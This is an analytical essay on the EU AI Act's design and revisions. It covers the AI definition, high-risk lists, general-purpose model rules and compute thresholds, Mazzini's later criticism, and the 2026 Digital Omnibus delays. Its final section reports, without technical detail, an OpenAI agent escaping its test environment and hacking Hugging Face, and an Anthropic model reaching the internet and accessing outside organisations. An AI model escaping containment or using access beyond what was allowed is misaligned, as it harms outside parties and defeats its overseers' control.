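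The drafters changed the definition of AI mainly by adding "content" to the possible outputs, so that it would cover deepfakes, and by tying it to the list of techniques in Annex I, as Article 3 shows in the Council working paper *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021). Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) calls the combination of a broad definition and specific listed uses a "hybrid approach".

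The law was meant to apply regardless of technique, but the proposal defined AI by a list of techniques. The Commission defended the list as wide and said it could update it. Officials had considered covering only machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data, but decided that this would distort competition between techniques and soon be out of date. A firm could also have escaped the law by switching methods. The Parliament and the Council later removed the power to update the definition, a change Mazzini told Aurora Live he regretted. The legal article *Technology neutrality as a way to future-proof regulation* treats the definition as one of three factors that decide how well the Act will age, and finds that the Act departs from technology neutrality in some respects.

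The breadth of the definition matters mainly for the listed uses, because those carry legal duties. If an employer scores job applicants with a paper checklist that gives two points for a degree and takes one away for a gap in employment, the proposal does not apply. If someone turns the checklist into a program, it may count as a logic-based system under Annex I, which would make it high-risk. The applicants get the same scores either way, and the scoring is just as unfair. If the danger lies in the use, it is hard to see why only the program needs a risk management process and a CE mark.

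The Commission argued that AI has features that make existing law harder to enforce. Discrimination law already covers a paper checklist, but a victim may be unable to prove discrimination by a system that is opaque, changes as it learns and depends on data that outsiders cannot see. This is a good argument for regulating machine learning, but a much weaker one for regulating a checklist in code, which anyone with access can read line by line. Officials wrote in the Impact Assessment that most AI systems then in use were rule-based, and that rule-based algorithms suit tasks that demand high reliability. By their own account, then, the definition covered many systems without the features that were supposed to justify the law.

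Scale is a better reason to include such programs. A manager with a paper form can treat dozens of people unfairly, while a program can do so to every applicant at every company that buys it. The Commission's criteria for high risk included the number of people affected. But any software can operate at that scale, so by this reasoning the law should cover automated decisions in general and would not need a definition of AI.

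## How well has the design held up since 2021?

### Models without an intended purpose

Sorting by intended purpose works for a program sold to rank job applicants, but works badly for a general-purpose AI model such as the ones behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Such a model can help with homework, summarise a contract or compare CVs, and its developer has no reason to declare any one of these as its purpose. If the developer writes in the instructions only that the model answers questions, the model fits no entry in Annex III.

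The 2021 proposal covered generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, indirectly. Mazzini told Brave that the proposal's definition of AI included it, but that the drafters had not foreseen specific rules for it. Whoever sold a finished chatbot or hiring program built on a language model was responsible for meeting the duties that applied to it. A recital added that suppliers of "pre-trained models" should cooperate with the seller "as appropriate", but recitals create no duties of their own. A ten-person start-up would have had to vouch for training data that only the model's developer had seen.

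The Council had noticed the gap before ChatGPT. Its position of 6 December 2022 would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems and left the Commission to work out how. In June 2023 the Parliament went further and proposed duties for developers of foundation models, another name for general-purpose models. Mazzini (2025) counts four trilogue meetings between July and December 2023 in *EU AI Act*, his slides for a talk in Zurich. He told the Taiwanese magazine Global Views that without ChatGPT the chapter on general-purpose models "would never have existed", according to TVBS News' *AI rules too ambiguous, says architect of EU’s AI Act*. That is probably true of the chapter in its present form, although the Council's text suggests that some rules were coming anyway.

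The Act as adopted divides general-purpose AI models by whether they pose "systemic risk". Providers of any general-purpose model must write technical documentation, give information about the model to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the models pose systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

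Negotiators needed a line between the groups, and Mazzini told Samila that they had to find it very quickly. They settled on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, which he called "the only somewhat clear criterion". President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had used the same measure, and Mazzini said it played a key role in their thinking. He also saw compute as reflecting both the size of the model and the amount of training data.

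Engineers often estimate the compute needed to train a language model as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the Act's threshold of 10²⁵. With twice the data, it would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and exceed the threshold.

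A developer can work out this figure before training starts, but it measures the computation used to train a model, while the law is meant to address what the model can do. Ho Chih-hsing, a legal scholar at Taiwan's Academia Sinica, asked in the Global Views article what justifies covering GPT-4 and exempting GPT-3.5. Better training methods also let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so a fixed threshold misses more models of that ability as time passes.

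The Act partly addresses this. A model that crosses the compute threshold is only presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and its provider may contest the presumption. The Commission can change the threshold, and it can designate a model below it on other grounds. Mazzini told Samila that this power was crucial to making the rules last. Compute is defensible as a first filter that officials keep adjusting.

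Mazzini thinks the move from regulating applications to regulating models helped make the Act too complicated. His Zurich slides call the model rules vague, with "essential details" left to a code of practice. *Technology neutrality as a way to future-proof regulation* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that the specific provisions for general-purpose models "significantly improved" the Act's scope and its chances of lasting. The article has the better case on scope, because without those provisions the companies that know most about these models would have had almost no duties. Mazzini may also be right that the rules are vaguely drafted.

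Legislators also fixed a weakness in the original method of classifying systems by their intended purpose. Under Article 25 of the Act as adopted, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. This covers an employer who buys a chatbot to answer questions about parking and then uses it to rank job applicants.

### Lists in place of risk assessments

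Martin Ebers and other legal scholars have criticised the tiers themselves. They argue that a law described as risk-based should assess risks, whereas the Act mostly sorts systems using fixed lists. Such lists include some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones.

Education gives an example of the first error. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* describes an American entrepreneur whose software identifies gaps in each pupil's knowledge and adapts the lessons. The software is high-risk because it evaluates learning outcomes and steers learning. He could sell it in Europe if it met the requirements, and the Act would ban only a feature that inferred pupils' emotions. The entrepreneur overstated the law when he said he would stay out of the European market because such a product would soon be illegal there. Still, a program that picks the next fractions exercise has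 to meet broadly the same requirements as one that decides who gets into university, and it is hard to believe that the two are equally dangerous.

The changes since 2021 show how much the first lists missed. Legislators expanded the high-risk list to include systems meant to influence how people vote, which Commission officials had deliberately left out, and systems that price life and health insurance. They also made emotion recognition generally high-risk, so the shop camera that judges whether customers are pleased, which originally faced only disclosure duties, is now in that tier. The number of prohibited practices grew from four to eight, and the new ones include building facial recognition databases by scraping pictures from the internet, as Clearview did.

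The main argument for lists is legal certainty, which was the Commission's own reason for choosing them. Competitors and journalists can also check the lists when they suspect a product of breaking the law. If providers had to estimate their own risk, those with the most to hide would have the strongest incentive to underestimate it. The Commission can also update Annex III, and the Act as adopted lets it remove uses as well as add them.

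Legislators then added a limited assessment of individual systems. Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm because it only:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing a person's assessment;
- prepares for an assessment.

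A program that profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics, can never use this exception. Software that sorts job applications by language could therefore escape the high-risk tier, but software that ranks the applicants could not. The exception removes some of the tier's excess coverage, but it brings back some of the uncertainty the drafters wanted to avoid, because a provider must first decide whether its software's task is "narrow".

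The Commission's power to update the Act does not extend to adding prohibited practices, which requires a new law. It therefore could not, by itself, ban the AI apps that people began using to make fake nude pictures of others. The Parliament and the Council added the ban in 2026, and the European Commission's *AI Act* now lists it as the ninth prohibited practice. They could act fairly quickly because a law amending the Act was already before them. The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025) calls the idea of a "future-proof" law an illusion and recommends that the Act include ways of tracking its effects, good and bad, and changing course. Without such evidence, the Commission would have little basis for deciding when to amend a list.

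Nobody has settled how much AI is high-risk either. The Commission's cost estimate assumed 5–15% of applications. In 2023 the German initiative appliedAI tried to classify 106 systems used in companies. It put 18% in the high-risk tier and could not tell whether another 40% belonged there. The sample was small and not representative, but the 40% figure weakens the argument that the lists provide certainty. Lawmakers added more listed uses and new exceptions after that study, so neither estimate describes the adopted Act very well.

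Other scholars object to weighing risks at all where rights are at stake. Article 9 of the Act as adopted requires the provider to reduce risks until those that remain are "judged to be acceptable", and the provider usually makes that judgment first. Engineers reason this way about toys and lifts. But if a program rejects a woman because of her ethnic origin, its fair treatment of 99 other applicants does not make that wrong acceptable.

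The usual answer to critics of the 2021 proposal is that it left people's other rights alone. Discrimination law would still protect someone rejected by a program, and the proposal only added checks that made discrimination less likely. This answer was incomplete, because she would have had no way to find out why the program rejected her. The Act as adopted gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on most kinds of Annex III system significantly affects them. It also requires public bodies and some private ones to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use such a system. The critics' objection still has some force, because a company still makes the initial decision about how much risk to other people's rights is tolerable.

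### What Mazzini would now do differently

Mazzini's public criticism grew sharper after he left the Commission. Androuët's parliamentary question cites a Bloomberg article of August 2024 in which he said that "the regulatory bar may have been placed too high". Spence published the fullest version of his view, in Mazzini's words, on the website of Brighteye in March and April 2025. Brighteye is a venture capital firm that invests in education companies, and its readers have an interest in lighter rules for start-ups, but Mazzini has made similar points elsewhere.

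Mazzini criticised bans that ignore context. He argued that emotion recognition could help teachers see whether pupils are engaged, or support mental health care, and that data protection law already restricts profiling. He would have preferred safeguards to a ban in schools and workplaces. The ban has an exception for medical and safety reasons, so it allows some of the uses he had in mind. It also reflects a difference in power that his examples leave out, since pupils and employees can seldom refuse to be watched.

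He made the same complaint about the ban on inferring race, political opinions and similar traits from biometric data. He said the ban applies even though a developer might need to detect race to find out whether a system is biased. The ban expressly excludes the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, which weakens his example. A developer who labels test photographs to compare error rates between groups can probably rely on that exclusion.

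Mazzini is also concerned about small firms. The Act gives them lower assessment fees, simpler forms and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under an authority's supervision. He doubted that these measures reduce the burden much, and wanted to exempt companies below a certain turnover from certain duties. He conceded that small companies can build harmful systems too. Three people can write a hiring program that ranks applicants at hundreds of employers. An exemption by turnover would lower the cost of entering the market, but it would be based on the size of the company instead of the risk to the applicants.

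Mazzini has changed his mind most about making the law horizontal, covering all industries. He said that if he were advising on AI policy now, he would recommend "starting sector by sector". In his view, the horizontal law had proved hard to manage precisely and had ended up too broad. He thought it might have gone better with a few clear high-risk uses and a system of supervision that authorities built and tested gradually.

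Mazzini's later approach drops one of the three choices behind the 2021 proposal, a single law for all sectors, at least as a starting point. It keeps the other two, the focus on uses and the grading of duties by risk, though with a much shorter list at the top. The Zurich slides of August 2025 still include the line "Use is what matters (good or bad)". They also list "limited scope in use cases, with flexibility" as one of his original ideas. This is partly fair, because the Parliament and the Council added many of the provisions he dislikes. But the 2021 proposal was already a horizontal law with eight high-risk areas, and he had defended that choice as recently as early 2024.

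Mazzini went further in a September 2025 interview with the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung, quoted by Silicon Continent. He wanted to stop the Act and undo the parts that already applied, or to change it substantially. He now doubted "whether AI technology should be regulated at all" and thought it would have been better to close specific gaps in existing law. Closing gaps is consistent with regulating uses of AI, but it would leave little of the four-tier structure, since most gaps could be closed in sector-specific law.

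Mazzini blamed much of the Act's problems on the time pressure and alarm that followed ChatGPT's release. Erixon, who remembers him from the early discussions as a thoughtful official, doubts in *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?* that the rules for AI models are the main problem. He finds deeper faults in the Act's basic legal concepts and in its attempt to protect rights through a law about one technology. Silicon Continent argues that the rush of 2023 cannot explain the high-risk categories or the many national authorities, because both were in the text before ChatGPT was released.

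### Late standards and later deadlines

The toy-law model had a practical weakness unrelated to ChatGPT. It needs harmonised standards, and those for AI were late. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to produce them by April 2025, a deadline it later extended to August 2025. The bodies missed both dates. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) explains that many member states had also been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the law.

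The Commission therefore proposed amending the Act on 19 November 2025. The Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026 and adopted the changes as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main dates are now as follows.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
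| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, and most other rules |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition, on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for Annex III uses, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products, originally due on 2 August 2027 |

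More than five years after the Commission published its proposal, the high-risk requirements at its centre are behind schedule and still do not apply to anyone. Claims that they have worked or failed are premature, because there is no record yet of whether they make hiring programs fairer or medical devices safer.

During the negotiations the Parliament also tried to give up part of the horizontal law. It proposed moving all the laws in Section A of the product annex to Section B, which already contained the laws on cars and aircraft. The Act would then no longer have applied directly to AI in toys, machinery or medical devices. Agence Europe's *AI omnibus, European Commission confident of agreement* reports that Spain, the Netherlands and several other countries opposed this, while a German state secretary wanted to move only the industrial laws. Mazzini had raised a similar question a year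 earlier about whether each sector should regulate its own AI.

The delay pleased few people. *AI Omnibus deal*, from the digital rights network EDRi, urged legislators to reject a text that postponed protections before they had started. *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026), from the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, supported the postponement but also called for structural reform. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels only gained time. That assessment is right about the high-risk requirements, which companies will face in much the same form in late 2027.

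### Harm before a product is sold

The rules for models, which the 2021 proposal lacked, were the first to be enforced. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information from providers, evaluate their models and restrict their sale, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its annual turnover. The first serious use of these powers concerns harm that did not result from anyone selling or using a product.

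In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. During tests at Anthropic, a model reached the internet and gained access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Among other things, the office asked whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

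Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a spokesperson had said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

It is unclear whether the Act covers the two incidents, both of which happened during tests. Product law generally applies once a company places something on the market, which makes sense for toys, because a toy cannot hurt the public while it is still in the factory. Article 2 of the Act likewise excludes research, testing and development before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. Some lawyers therefore conclude that the Act does not cover the incidents. The exclusion does not extend to "testing in real world conditions",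 but the Act defines this as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape from a laboratory hardly fits that definition.

Bloomberg's sources also suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives this some support, because it requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would add little if the duty began only at release. But a company is the provider of a model only if it places that model on the market, so the argument is much stronger for a model that was already on sale, or later went on sale, than for one that was never released.
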